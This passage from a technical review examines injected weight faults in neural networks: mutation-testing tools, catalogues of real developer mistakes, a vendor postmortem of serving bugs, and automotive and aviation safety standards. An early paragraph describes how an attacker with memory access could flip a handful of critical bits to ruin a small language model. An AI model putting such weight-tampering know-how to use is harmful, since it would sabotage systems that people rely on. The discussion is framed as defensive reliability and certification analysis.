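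A fault model that simulates the wrong kind of fault can lead designers to choose the wrong network, however harsh it is. When Ning and colleagues searched for network structures that tolerate stuck weights, the search favoured ordinary convolutions, but a search for tolerance of arithmetic faults favoured types of convolution that need fewer operations. Each operation is another chance for an arithmetic error.

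Random faults of any severity are also a poor guide to deliberate ones, because an attacker who can change memory will look for the most damaging bits and flip only those. In the 8-bit language model OPT-125M, about one random flip in four million would hit one of the estimated 180 ruinous bits, while an attacker who knows where they are needs only one flip. A low average rate of harmful flips therefore offers no protection against attack. Protection requires either a guarantee that covers the worst flips the attacker can make or a defence that keeps the attacker away from the weights.

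## Do injected weight faults resemble the mistakes made in building a network?

Many faults in a finished network come from its builders' mistakes, such as mislabeled data, an unsuitable loss function or unscaled inputs. Software engineers have long planted artificial mistakes in programs to check whether their tests catch them. Since 2018 they have done the same with neural networks, sometimes altering the trained weights to represent human error rather than damaged hardware.

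### Planting defects to check a test set

In mutation testing of ordinary software, engineers make many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. A test set kills a mutant if at least one test gives a different result on the mutant than on the original program. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. If the tests kill 80 of 100 mutants, the other 20 either contain defects that the tests cannot detect or behave exactly like the original.

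*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) traces the reasoning behind mutation testing to two hypotheses from 1978. The first is that competent programmers write nearly correct code, so small changes to it resemble their real mistakes. The second is that tests that detect simple errors also detect more complex ones. Several large studies support the second hypothesis for ordinary programs. But a neural network has little code to mutate, because most of its behaviour comes from training.

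*DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposes sixteen ways to make mutants. Eight change the training data or training code, so the network has to be retrained. These methods either duplicate, mislabel, remove, reorder or add noise to some of the data, or they remove a layer, add one, or remove a layer's activation functions. The other eight alter a network that is already trained, and five of those amount to weight faults.

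| Change to the trained network | Equivalent weight fault |
|---|---|
| Gaussian fuzzing: add random noise to selected weights | Additive noise on a few weights |
| Weight shuffling: rearrange a neuron's incoming weights | Several wrong weights in one neuron |
| Neuron effect blocking: silence a neuron | All its outgoing weights lost |
| Neuron activation inverse: reverse the sign of a neuron's sum | Sign flips in all its incoming weights and its bias |
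| Neuron switch: exchange two neurons in a layer | Two groups of weights swapped |

The remaining three deactivate a layer, add one, or remove activation functions. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) points out that these operators resemble those of MuNN, another 2018 proposal, which also changes weight values in trained models.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues altered 1% of the data, weights or neurons and discarded mutants with error rates above 20% because they differed too much from the original. A hardware engineer would be most interested in the discarded mutants. For example, LeNet-5 with a flipped top exponent bit is wrong about 90% of the time, so it would be discarded.

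The mutation score also had to change, since a large test set kills almost any mutant. The new score counts the classes killed in each mutant. A test set kills a class if it contains an image of that class that the original network classifies correctly and the mutant does not. With ten classes and two mutants, a test set that kills three classes in one mutant and seven in the other scores 10 out of 20, or 50%.

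In a check of the method, test sets drawn evenly from all classes scored higher than test sets drawn mostly from one class, as they should, whether the mutants came from retraining or from altered weights. But changing 1% of the weights is not comparable to changing 1% of the data. In the smallest digit classifier, mutants made by altering the trained network got 4.38% of the evenly drawn test images wrong, compared with 0.23% for mutants made by altering the data or code.

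Ma, Zhang and colleagues state that their mutants are meant only to measure the quality of test data, not to simulate human faults. Nobody shuffles a neuron's weights by accident, but this doesn't undermine their method. It is a problem when researchers use such mutants in place of real faults, for example to judge whether a tool can find or repair bugs.

### What developers get wrong

The most detailed catalogue of real mistakes comes from Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*. They read 1,059 discussions and code changes from the programming sites Stack Overflow and GitHub, of which 149 described faults specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners added 226 more reports. They sorted the 375 reports into 92 types in five main classes:

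- **Model:** an unsuitable type of network, too many or too few layers, or the wrong activation function.
- **Tensors and inputs:** tables of numbers with the wrong shape, type or format.
- **Training:** poor data, missing or wrong preprocessing, and a badly chosen loss function, learning rate or optimiser. This is the largest class.
- **GPU usage:** for example, a reference to the wrong device or a faulty transfer of data to it.
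- **API:** incorrect calls to the software library.

The most frequent type was missing preprocessing, such as not scaling the inputs, with 33 reports, followed by wrong tensor shapes with 26. Too little training data came up 14 times in the interviews and never in the online material, and wrong labels came up 12 times in the interviews and once online. A plausible reason is that bad data may only make a network work poorly, which leaves the developer no error message to post. In a survey of 21 other developers, at least half had encountered the faults in 13 of the 15 categories they were asked about.

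None of the five classes covers a trained weight that later changes. The closest match is a faulty transfer to a GPU, which might corrupt weights. This is partly because Humbatova and colleagues were looking for problems that developers had traced to a cause in their own systems, and a random bit flip would rarely appear in such a record. The catalogue is therefore good evidence of which mistakes people make, but not of how often hardware corrupts weights. The counts also do not measure how dangerous each mistake is. A wrong tensor shape usually stops the program at once, but when one interviewee loaded data with its dimensions in the wrong order, the program ran anyway.

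### Deriving artificial defects from real ones

In *DeepCrime*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) turned this catalogue into a mutation tool. They went through the taxonomy and two other collections of real faults, left out those that cause crashes, and designed an operator to imitate each remaining kind, 35 in all. They built 24 of these. All of them act before training, for example by mislabelling or removing training data, lowering the learning rate, replacing the loss function or removing the biases from a layer.

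Training is partly random, so two correct networks trained from the same program disagree on some inputs. A single changed answer is therefore not enough to distinguish a retrained mutant from the original. Humbatova and colleagues train the original and each mutant 20 times and count the mutant as killed only if the difference in accuracy is statistically significant and reasonably large. This required 13,400 training runs in their experiments on five systems.

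The mutation score also takes the strength of the defect into account. Suppose the training set itself can detect the removal of 5% or more of the data, while the test set detects only removals of 25% or more. If the strongest removal is 99%, the score is

$$\frac{0.99 - 0.25}{0.99 - 0.05} \approx 0.79$$

They compared the tool with DeepMutation++, a successor to DeepMutation that alters trained networks. For each system, they used the normal test set and a deliberately weakened one. For the two classifiers, the weak set contained only inputs that the network classified with complete confidence. A good mutation tool should give the weak set a much lower score. The table shows how much the score fell.

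| System | Altered trained network (DeepMutation++) | Altered data or training (DeepCrime) |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 14% | 88% |
| Speaker recognition | 27% | 45% |
| Steering angle for a simulated car | 3% | 100% |
| Direction of gaze | 17% | 33% |

DeepCrime distinguished the test sets better in all four systems, but some of the gap may come from how the two tools calculate their scores. DeepMutation++ averages the share of mutants that each test input kills, while DeepCrime checks whether the whole test set shows a significant drop in accuracy. Humbatova and colleagues suggest two other explanations, that DeepCrime's operators imitate real faults and that they act before training. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and DeepCrime's greater sensitivity doesn't show that its faults are realistic.

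### Moving all the weights or only a few

Training mistakes and weight faults probably differ for a more basic reason. Training fits all the weights jointly to the data, so a mistake in the data can move all of them towards a function that is coherent but wrong. An injected fault starts from a good set of weights and changes a few of them.

A single linear neuron without a bias makes this precise. Let each row of $X$ hold one training input and let $y$ hold the labels. Training that minimises squared error gives the weights

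$$w = (X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

If every label is off by the corresponding entry of $e$, the weights shift by

$$U = (X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}e$$

Suppose someone records distances in feet instead of metres. Each label is then 3.28 times too large, and so is every weight. A neuron that should have 100 weights of 0.01 has 100 weights of 0.0328, so it outputs 3.28 instead of 1 when all its inputs are 1.

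When all inputs are 1, a neuron with one faulty weight that jumps from 0.01 to 2.29 can produce the same output as a neuron trained on labels in feet. If the input to that weight changes to 0, the neuron with the weight fault outputs 0.99, which is correct, while the neuron trained on feet outputs 3.25. The error from the weight fault depends on one input, whereas the labelling mistake causes the same relative error whatever the inputs are.

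The formula also shows that the two kinds of fault can coincide, since a single weight that is off by $d$ has the same effect as training on labels that are all off by $d$ times that weight's input. A person seems unlikely to mislabel data this way by accident, though. Deep networks have no such simple formula, and some mistakes, such as a few wrong labels in one rare class, may have very local effects.

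Piuri's networks and NASA's aircraft controller recovered from most weight faults when they were retrained on correct data, but retraining on labels in feet only reproduces the mistake. Methods that make a network more tolerant of weight faults don't help either. Training with noise on the weights, for example, would teach the neuron to keep giving distances in feet even when its weights are slightly damaged.

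### Do mutants fail on the same inputs as real faults?

Ahmed and colleagues compare how networks behave, since comparing weights directly would reveal little: two correct networks trained from different starting points can have very different weights. They collected 86 real faults from four public datasets, 19 in training data and 67 in training programs, each with a corrected version. They used DeepCrime and DeepMutation++ to make mutants from the corrected versions, then checked whether the mutants failed on the same test inputs as the networks with the real faults.

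They trained each version five times. For a test input $t$, let $m_t$ be the share of runs in which the corrected network is right and the mutant wrong, and let $f_t$ be the same share for the real fault. They then calculated

$$\text{coupling} = \frac{\sum_t \min(m_t, f_t)}{\sum_t m_t} \qquad\qquad \text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_t \min(m_t, f_t)}{\sum_t \max(m_t, f_t)}$$

Suppose a real fault always causes errors on 40 of 100 inputs, and a mutant always causes errors on 10, including 8 of those 40. Coupling is 8/10, or 0.8, because most inputs that expose the mutant also expose the fault. Similarity is only 8/42, or 0.19, because the mutant reproduces few of the fault's errors.

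Retrained mutants had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median similarity for 64. Mutants made by altering trained networks led for the other 30 and 22, respectively. Ahmed and colleagues gave all ties to the retrained mutants, which could have inflated their lead because both measures were near zero for most mutants of either kind on seven faults. If all seven were credited to the retrained mutants, excluding them still leaves those mutants ahead for 49 of the remaining 79 faults on coupling and 57 on similarity.

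Mutants made by retraining resemble the real faults more closely than mutants made by changing a trained network, but the difference is much smaller than the gap between either kind and a perfect match. Median coupling was above 0.5 for most of the retraining operators and about 0.6 for the best. Among the operators that change a trained network, blocking neurons scored highest, at about 0.5. Median similarity ranged from about 0.15 to 0.25 for the retraining operators and stayed below 0.2 for the others.

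Even a coupling of 0.5 can arise by chance. If a real fault causes errors on half of all inputs, a mutant that fails on randomly chosen inputs will have a coupling of 0.5 on average. DeepMutation++ keeps only mutants that retain most of the original accuracy, which limits their similarity to severe faults. For example, a mutant that fails on 10 inputs cannot have a similarity above 0.25 to a fault that causes errors on 40, even if all 10 are shared.

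Retraining itself may explain some of the advantage, since real faults and DeepCrime mutants both involve it, while altered copies of a trained network do not. The operator that removes the validation data had among the highest coupling, even though it made no detectable difference in any of the five systems in the original DeepCrime study. Plausibly, retraining a network for any reason changes its answers on inputs close to the boundary between two classes. Retraining the correct program without any defect and measuring how strongly it couples to the real faults would be a useful control.

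Faults in training data were the hardest to imitate, with similarity below 0.4 for every kind of mutant. This gap is serious because interviewees in the taxonomy often mentioned poor data. The sample was also limited to faults that someone had reproduced, in classifiers written with one software library, and one classifier had only 13 training examples. Many of the real faults combined several mistakes, whereas each mutant contained one. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) gives the example of a fix that changes both an activation function and the loss function.

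Researchers have nevertheless started to prefer retrained mutants when they need artificial mistakes. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) uses DeepCrime mutants because they imitate faults that developers encounter. These mutants require a lot of computing time. The benchmark contains 25 of them, but the evaluation leaves out some because a single experiment with the repair tools would have taken more than 48 hours. According to Ahmed and colleagues, earlier comparisons found that altering trained networks is about 60 to 150 times as fast as retraining them. *MuFF* (2025), which proposes a new tool for altering trained networks, acknowledges that changes in trained weights are hard to connect to real faults. It also notes that accuracy filters like the one in DeepMutation++ can, with a strict threshold, discard every mutant or keep only those that no test can distinguish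 from the original.

### Three bugs in a deployed language model

Mistakes can also occur after training, when engineers put a finished network into service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives three reasons why answers from the company's Claude language models got worse in August and early September 2025.

1. From 5 August, the system sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic.
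2. On 25 August, engineers deployed a wrong configuration to servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. The models then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer.
3. New code for choosing the next token triggered a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. A fast but approximate search for the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results.

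As far as Anthropic's account goes, these errors arose in the routing, the server configuration and the selection of tokens, and the weights were unchanged from training. All three were systematic faults, although the compiler bug looked random from outside. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the behaviour changed with unrelated factors such as whether debugging tools were switched on.

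Tests of weight faults would have missed the causes. Anthropic reports that its own evaluations did not capture the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The model's tolerance of small errors thus made a fault in the surrounding software harder to detect. This is one company's account of its own failure, and it concerns answer quality rather than physical harm, so it doesn't show how common such causes are elsewhere.

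### What a test set that misses damage tells us

Someone who uses weight mutants could reply that realism doesn't matter much, because a test set that cannot distinguish a good network from a damaged one is weak, whatever caused the damage.

If an injected weight fault changes the network's behaviour in its intended use and every test still passes, the test set needs improving. For example, if noise on 1% of the weights makes a classifier miss half the bicycles without failing a test, the test set needs more bicycles. Some evidence suggests that improving a test set to detect known mutants also helps it detect others. *DeepMetis* (2021) generates additional inputs to detect mutants that a test set misses. This raised the share of mutants detected by 63% on average, and the larger test sets also exposed mutants that the tool had not used. But those mutants came from DeepCrime too, so the result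 doesn't establish that tests chosen to detect weight faults will detect training mistakes.

We can conclude much less from the reply about a test set that passes. Suppose a network was trained on data with no cyclists at dusk, and the test set has none either. If the test set contains 10,000 daytime images, a mutant that gets an extra 1% of them wrong produces 100 visible errors. The test set could therefore kill every mutant without containing any image that reveals the missing data.

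Mutation testing also takes the original network as its reference. Ma, Zhang and colleagues first remove every test input that the original gets wrong, because only a correct answer can turn into a wrong one. The score therefore excludes inputs that expose existing mistakes. An ordinary accuracy test would count those inputs, but it would still miss any mistake that the test labels share with the training labels. The neuron that learned distances in feet would pass every test written in feet, and its mutants would fail because their answers differed from its wrong one.

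Deliberately damaging a model before the incident might have revealed that Anthropic's evaluations could not detect occasional wrong tokens, but it would not have tested whether requests reached the right server, because routing happens outside the network. After the incident, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and it planned to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users.

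## What do safety standards ask about faults in neural networks?

Safety standards distinguish random hardware faults from systematic faults, which are mistakes made by the people who build the system. They set numerical limits on how often random hardware faults may cause a dangerous failure. Nobody can reliably estimate how often a mistake in a specification will cause a failure, so for systematic faults the standards prescribe how carefully people must work. Results from weight-fault experiments mostly belong in the calculation for random hardware faults, as one of several inputs.

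### Targets for random hardware faults

IEC 61508 is the general standard for the safety of electronic and programmable systems. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and a function that controls a greater risk needs a higher level. For functions in continuous or frequent use, the hardware limits are:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Safe failure fraction needed without redundancy |
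|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 10⁻⁵ | 60% |
| SIL 2 | Below 10⁻⁶ | 90% |
| SIL 3 | Below 10⁻⁷ | 99% |
| SIL 4 | Below 10⁻⁸ | Not achievable |

The safe failure fraction is the share of a component's failures that are harmless or that built-in diagnostics detect. The percentages in the table apply to complex components such as processors. With one redundant component, the same fraction is enough for the next level up.

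ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Its safety levels run from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. It gives default hardware targets for ASIL B, C and D, but those for ASIL B are only recommendations.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | Below 10⁻⁷ | At least 90% | At least 60% |
| ASIL C | Below 10⁻⁷ | At least 97% | At least 80% |
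| ASIL D | Below 10⁻⁸ | At least 99% | At least 90% |

Let $\lambda$ be the hourly rate of all faults in the safety-related hardware. Some of these faults are dangerous on their own because nothing catches them, and they occur at the rate $\lambda_u$. Others stay hidden and do harm only in combination with another fault, at the rate $\lambda_h$. The two metrics are

$$\text{single-point} = 1 - \frac{\lambda_u}{\lambda} \qquad\qquad \text{latent} = 1 - \frac{\lambda_h}{\lambda - \lambda_u}$$

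A broken error-correction circuit is a typical latent fault. It does no harm until a bit flips, and then nothing repairs the bit.

A fault-injection campaign can estimate $q$, the share of faults that are harmful. If nothing else catches those faults, the single-point metric is $1 - q$ and the rate of dangerous failures is $q\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the hourly fault rate. Injecting faults in software doesn't measure $\lambda$, so it can support a figure for the single-point metric but not for the rate of dangerous failures.

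A network can tolerate nearly every fault and still fail too often if faults are frequent. The earlier example had 25 million 32-bit weights in unprotected memory, with an assumed 60,000 bit flips per 10⁹ hours. If only flips of the top exponent bit are dangerous, $q$ is 1/32 and the single-point metric for this memory is 96.9%, above the 90% for ASIL B. But the dangerous failure rate is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 19 times the ASIL B limit and almost 190 times the ASIL D limit.

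### Rigour against systematic faults

ISO 26262 gives no failure rate for software. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, describe the standard's principle as developing software with enough rigour to make the remaining risk acceptable. Part 6 applies this principle through 83 methods for design, verification and testing. It recommends more of these methods, or recommends them more strongly, as the ASIL rises.

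A very low but non-zero error rate is acceptable for hardware because random failures are unavoidable, but software developers can eliminate every error on inputs they already know about. Salay and Czarnecki infer that each failure on the test set is serious and needs careful assessment, whatever the ASIL. Few networks reach 100% accuracy, and a classifier with 98% accuracy on 10,000 test images would leave 200 failures to assess.

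Both tracks concern systems that malfunction, but a network can also be inadequate while working as built, for example because low sun blinds the camera or the training data contained no cyclists at dusk. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers these hazards, along with foreseeable misuse. Salay and Czarnecki, writing while the standard was still in development, note that it handles such limitations through hazard analysis, scenarios and tests of the whole vehicle, but not through requirements on how to develop the software. Injecting weight faults is of little use for assessing these hazards, since they exist even when every weight is correct.

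### Randomly altered weights as a software test

Salay and Czarnecki judged whether each requirement in Part 6 of the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 makes sense for a component that learned from labelled examples. The two main obstacles they identify are that nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like and that people can't read a trained network as they would a program.

To estimate how much this matters, they counted the recommended methods that remain usable, giving double weight to the highly recommended ones. Without a specification, about half of the verification and testing methods remain usable. With a specification but an unreadable model, 97% of the testing methods and only 26% of the verification methods remain usable.

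Part 6 lists fault injection as one of five methods for testing a software unit. Salay and Czarnecki consider it applicable to machine learning if the injected faults suit the type of model. For neural networks, they give the example of randomly altering the weights of a trained network. This is their interpretation, not the standard's wording, and they don't specify how many weights to alter, by how much, or how well the network must perform afterwards.

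The requirement lists six properties that unit tests should demonstrate. Tests with altered weights are relevant mainly to one of them, robustness. They can also show whether a safety mechanism reacts, for example whether a range check raises an alarm when a weight becomes very large. They provide little evidence about whether the unit has the specified functionality and no unintended functionality, because they usually compare the altered network with the original trained network.

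Such a test would not meet the hardware targets either. A team could add 1% noise to a few weights and record this as a fault-injection test, yet learn nothing about faults in exponent bits or how often the chip's memory fails. For the hardware calculation, the injected faults must represent how the actual chip fails, and each needs a rate of occurrence.

Most of the new requirements that Salay and Czarnecki propose concern other matters. Under these requirements, developers should use machine learning only if they can't fully specify the task. For example, "detect obstacles within 10 metres" can be written as an ordinary program, but "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" can't. Developers should write down any partial specification they can, such as that a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall, and a separate specification for the data. The data should cover the range of possible inputs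 and represent the riskier ones better. Developers should also check for differences between training and operating conditions, and for changes in those conditions over time.

They also recommend architectures that limit the harm a bad network can do. In one, a conventionally programmed obstacle detector runs alongside the pedestrian classifier, and the vehicle relies only on the obstacle detector for safety. This protects against both damaged weights and poor training, provided the two components don't share the hardware that fails.

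### A partial safety case for an image classifier

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, built part of one from fault-injection results. They claim that range supervision, which checks whether the outputs of a layer stay within normal limits and replaces those that don't, reduces the risk from bit flips in memory. For each type of fault $i$, they write

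$$P_{\text{loss}}(i) = P_{\text{failure}}(i)\,\big[(1 - P_{\text{detection}}(i)) + (1 - P_{\text{mitigation}}(i))\big]$$

$$\text{Risk} = \sum_i P_{\text{loss}}(i)\times \text{Severity}(i)$$

where $P_{\text{failure}}$ is the probability that the fault occurs. If detection and mitigation each succeed 99% of the time, the bracket is 0.02, so 2% of faults lead to a loss. The argument therefore needs evidence on detection, mitigation and severity. Geissler and colleagues treat $P_{\text{failure}}$ as a fixed property of the hardware and give no value for it.

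Their fault hypothesis is that bits flip in the memory that holds 32-bit weights or the outputs of layers (neuron faults). To set the limits, they recorded the smallest and largest outputs on 143,000 training images. They tested three classifiers on 1,000 images from 20 ImageNet classes, injecting one fault at a time into any of the 32 bits. The table counts an image as misclassified if the network classifies it correctly without the fault but incorrectly with it.

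| Network and fault | Misclassified | Misclassifications detected | Share caused by the top exponent bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, weight | 1.8% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-50, neuron | 1.3% | 100% | 96.1% |
| VGG-16, weight | 2.4% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| VGG-16, neuron | 1.6% | 100% | 39.7% |
| AlexNet, weight | 2.2% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| AlexNet, neuron | 1.3% | 99.4% | 24.5% |

Detection works well for weight faults because nearly all the harm comes from one bit, and flipping that bit produces values far outside the normal range. False alarms were very rare for weight faults but more common for neuron faults. In VGG-16, 18% of the alarms for neuron faults came on images the network still classified correctly.

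For the mitigation experiments, Geissler and colleagues flipped only the sign bit and the eight exponent bits. They had seen no misclassifications from flips in the other 23 bits. This makes the test harsher, since a random flip among the nine bits caused about four times as many misclassifications as a random flip among all 32. Engineers therefore have to convert the results before multiplying them by the rate of all bit flips.

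With ten simultaneous weight faults, the unprotected networks misclassified at least half of the images. Three methods reduced the misclassification rate to about 1% or less. One sets outlying values to zero, and another, Backflip, uses the size of the wrong value to estimate which bit flipped and what the original value was. The third fills in the average of the layer's undamaged outputs. Ranger, which caps values at the limit, was clearly weaker against weight faults, especially in VGG-16 and AlexNet. Zeroing and Backflip were also the best against neuron faults, with misclassification rates below 0.5%.

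To assess severity, Geissler and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images from traffic cameras, which could help automated vehicles see more of the road. They sorted the 11 classes into vulnerable road users, other road users and background. They counted a misclassification as critical if it moved an object into a less vulnerable group, for example from pedestrian to car. They counted other misclassifications as harmless because these should make a vehicle behave similarly or more cautiously. This simplification is reasonable, but braking hard on a motorway for a pedestrian who isn't there is also dangerous.

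Critical errors made up less than 41% of misclassifications from weight faults and less than 78% of those from neuron faults, and range supervision didn't increase either share. Weight faults most often caused objects of other classes to be misclassified as "car", the class with the most training images. Neuron faults most often caused objects to be misclassified as background, which is always a critical error. The severity of a hardware fault therefore seems to depend partly on the training data, and a new training set could change it.

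### From a smaller risk to an acceptable one

Without a value for $P_{\text{failure}}$, the argument of Geissler and colleagues can show that the risk falls but not that it is low enough for a given ASIL. ResNet50 has about 25 million weights, so the assumed rate of 60,000 flips per 10⁹ hours applies to it. If 1.8% of those flips cause a misclassification, there are roughly 1,080 misclassifications in that time, while ASIL D allows ten dangerous failures over the same period from all the hardware that could cause them.

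If the system repairs the outlying values and keeps running, about 22 misclassifications remain, assuming mitigation cuts them fifty-fold, as the best methods did in the tests. If the system instead stops relying on the network after every alarm and reloads the weights, only the undetected 0.3% matter, or about three misclassifications. The same detector could miss or meet the target, depending on what the rest of the vehicle does after an alarm.

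Even these figures are uncertain, because the experiment measures the share of images misclassified, while the standard counts dangerous failures per hour. A flipped weight stays in memory while the network processes thousands of images, so a fault that is harmless on one image may do harm on another. But not every misclassified image endangers someone, since a vehicle may detect the same pedestrian correctly in the next image.

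The argument also relies on a fallback that Geissler and colleagues don't test. Some faults produce infinite values or "not a number", which the system can easily detect but range supervision can't always repair. With ten weight faults, this happened on 22% of images in VGG-16 and 26% in AlexNet, even with protection. Geissler and colleagues assume that the system can then switch to another classifier, stop the vehicle or run the calculation again. But running it again won't help with a flipped weight unless the system reloads the weight first.

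The range checks can also fail. If a bit flip raises a stored limit from 45 to an enormous number, that check will never raise an alarm again, and nobody will notice until a weight also fails. ISO 26262 has a separate metric for such latent faults, but the experiments include none. They also leave out faults in control circuits, which range checks can miss.

Finally, the traffic-camera test used only images that the undamaged network classified correctly, so the calculated risk excludes any pedestrians that the network misses even without faults. Geissler and colleagues fairly describe their safety case as prototypical and its arguments as building blocks for larger ones.

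### Newer documents for cars and industry

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers hardware faults, development mistakes and inadequate performance together for AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full international standard. According to the scope in *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, from the British standards body BSI, it addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour resulting from "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" in AI elements.

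Bit flips in a network's weights are random hardware errors. A network that performs badly because of gaps in its training data, or because operating conditions differ from those it was trained on, has an output insufficiency even if its hardware works perfectly. A manufacturer that tests only for bit flips therefore covers only part of one of the three categories.

The scope also includes interactions with AI outside the vehicle, such as external object detection, but not the development of those systems. For a traffic camera like the one Geissler and colleagues studied, the carmaker would have to consider what happens when the camera reports a pedestrian as a car. The camera's developers would need to follow guidance from their own field.

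Outside the car industry, the ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) distinguishes three uses of AI. A network can carry out a safety function itself, a conventional safety function can guard equipment that AI controls, or engineers can use AI to develop a safety function. As a technical report, it gives information but sets no requirements for manufacturers.

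The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series of technical specifications is meant to go further. BSI describes it as a guide for developers of safety-related systems that covers the same three uses, gives details on machine learning, and includes some discussion of how security threats affect safety. The third part contains examples. Voting and comments on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* closed in April 2026, according to its project record, so the document still had several stages to go.

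How much a weight fault matters depends on which of the three uses applies. If the network is the safety function, a flipped weight can disable the protection directly, and the hardware targets apply to the memory that holds the weights. If a conventional function guards the network, the hardware argument is mainly about the guard. The operating conditions still matter then, because the guard must recognise every dangerous situation the network could cause, whether through a flipped weight or poor training.

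### Aviation

Aviation software standards call for engineers to trace source code back to requirements, which is impossible for millions of learned weights. Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which both write aviation standards, has been working on a document for machine learning. It will have two names, ARP6983 and ED-324.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, describes a first issue that covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment. It also excludes the most critical functions. In aircraft, the highest assurance level it permits is C, which is for functions whose failure would have "major" consequences but not hazardous or catastrophic ones. For large aeroplanes, a major failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one up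 to once in a billion.

The draft keeps the separation between hardware and software. The committee treats sensors, graphics processors, memory and data links as hardware subject to random faults, so a flipped weight in memory belongs in the ordinary hardware analysis. It treats the deployed model as software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The same presentation equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. Both statements can be true only if "correct" means the model makes no more errors than its requirements allow. Those requirements come from the system level and cover performance, data quality and the development process.

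The document has taken longer than planned. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee still aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, the page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European half of the committee, listed ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting material, including use cases and a study of reinforcement learning, has a target date of June 2027.

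The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing guidance and binding rules at the same time. Its second concept paper on AI, from March 2024, covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations that don't require a person to be present. Comments are due by 12 August.

EASA began the rulemaking in November 2025 with a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07. It intends the rulemaking to carry the EU AI Act's requirements into aviation, and the terms of reference provide for general guidance on compliance, followed by changes to the rules for particular areas. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA was moving toward these area-specific requirements.

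EASA is fairly concrete about data and operating conditions. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) calls for evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain, the conditions its developers designed it for. Applicants should be able to explain how they selected and labelled their data and whether the data represent those conditions. They should validate the system in normal, abnormal and extreme cases, and after deployment they should monitor it for declining performance and for inputs that drift from the training data.

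EASA suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants, but none of them mentions hardware faults. Hardware does appear in the W-shaped development process that EASA described in a project with Daedalean, a company that develops machine learning for aircraft. In that process, developers verify the trained model, then implement it on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again. A weight-fault test would fit into the second verification, when engineers know which memory holds the weights, whether that memory corrects errors, and what the aircraft does when a check fails.

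## Which dangerous failures do weight-fault tests leave out?

A weight-fault test starts with a trained network that the developers have already accepted. It damages the weights and measures how much the network's behaviour changes, so it can't reveal anything that was wrong before the damage. How much this matters for certification depends on how many dangerous failures the network had before the test, and on whether work on weight faults also reduces them.

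### The argument in premises

The case against relying on weight-fault tests has four premises. This reconstruction combines points from several works, some of which are quite favorable to fault injection.

1. A certification argument must address every credible path to a hazard.
2. Weight-fault tests take the trained network as the standard of correct behaviour.
3. Many hazards arise while a trained network runs exactly as trained.
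4. Making a network tolerate weight faults does not remove those hazards.

Therefore, tolerance of weight faults cannot carry the claim that a system is safe.

The duty to address every credible path comes from regulation. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, summarise the European aviation rules as requiring systems to perform their intended function safely "under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions". A safety case may accept a rare hazard without eliminating it, but only after somebody has identified the hazard and argued that the risk is tolerable.

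Most weight-fault experiments use the fault-free network as the standard of correctness, so they leave out the mistakes it makes without any fault. Geissler and colleagues, for example, count a failure only if the fault-free network classified the image correctly. Suppose a network gets 50 of 1,000 images wrong without any fault, and a weight fault makes it misclassify 17 of the other 950. The reported failure rate is 1.8%. This excludes the 50 original mistakes, which occur on every device every day, whereas the 17 require a rare fault. Studies that report a loss of accuracy use the true labels, but the original mistakes cancel out when they compare the result with the fault-free accuracy. Proofs that check a network against written requirements, like those for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, are an exception.

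Hazards can also arise without any weight fault. Vidot and colleagues warn that learning can introduce unexpected behaviour that the usual development activities can neither measure nor prevent, with biased or mislabelled data and an inadequate learning process as possible causes. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) add hazards in which nothing malfunctions. A driver who thinks the steering assistance is smarter than it is may stop watching the road, and drivers who rarely steer may lose the skill to take over.

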